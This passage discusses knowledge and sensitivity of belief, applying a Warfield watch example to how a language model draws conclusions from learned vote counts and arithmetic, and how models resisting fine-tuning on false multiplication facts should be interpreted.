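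A conclusion can be sensitive even if it rests on a false premise. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* discusses an example by Ted Warfield. A man's watch shows 2:58, and he concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. It is really 2:56, but he still knows that he isn't late, because the watch wouldn't show 2:58 if it were after seven. The paper adds that he wouldn't know this about a meeting at 2:59. A watch that is two minutes off might show 2:58 even if he were late.

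Suppose a model has learnt that Berlin got 337 votes in 1991 and Bonn got 320, and concludes that Berlin won. Berlin's official count was 338, but the conclusion can still be sensitive, because no ordinary slip would have given Berlin a 17-vote lead if Bonn had won. The model might also conclude that Berlin got at least 337 votes. This conclusion is right, but partly by luck, because a source that is sometimes off by one might have given the same figure if Berlin had got 336.

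Mathematics is different because a model can work out an answer by reasoning instead of repeating one from the text. A model that has memorised "17 × 24 = 408" depends on whoever wrote it down, whereas one that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them doesn't need to have seen the answer before. It did learn to multiply from text, and the small models that Krestnikov trained from scratch learnt a consistent false rule about as well as the true one. But once a model has learnt the right rules, it can correct a text that breaks them.

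The results of an experiment with altered text then have to be interpreted in the opposite way. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on thousands of documents stating that 17 × 24 is 418, and the model still works out the correct answer, 408, its failure to follow the text counts in its favour.
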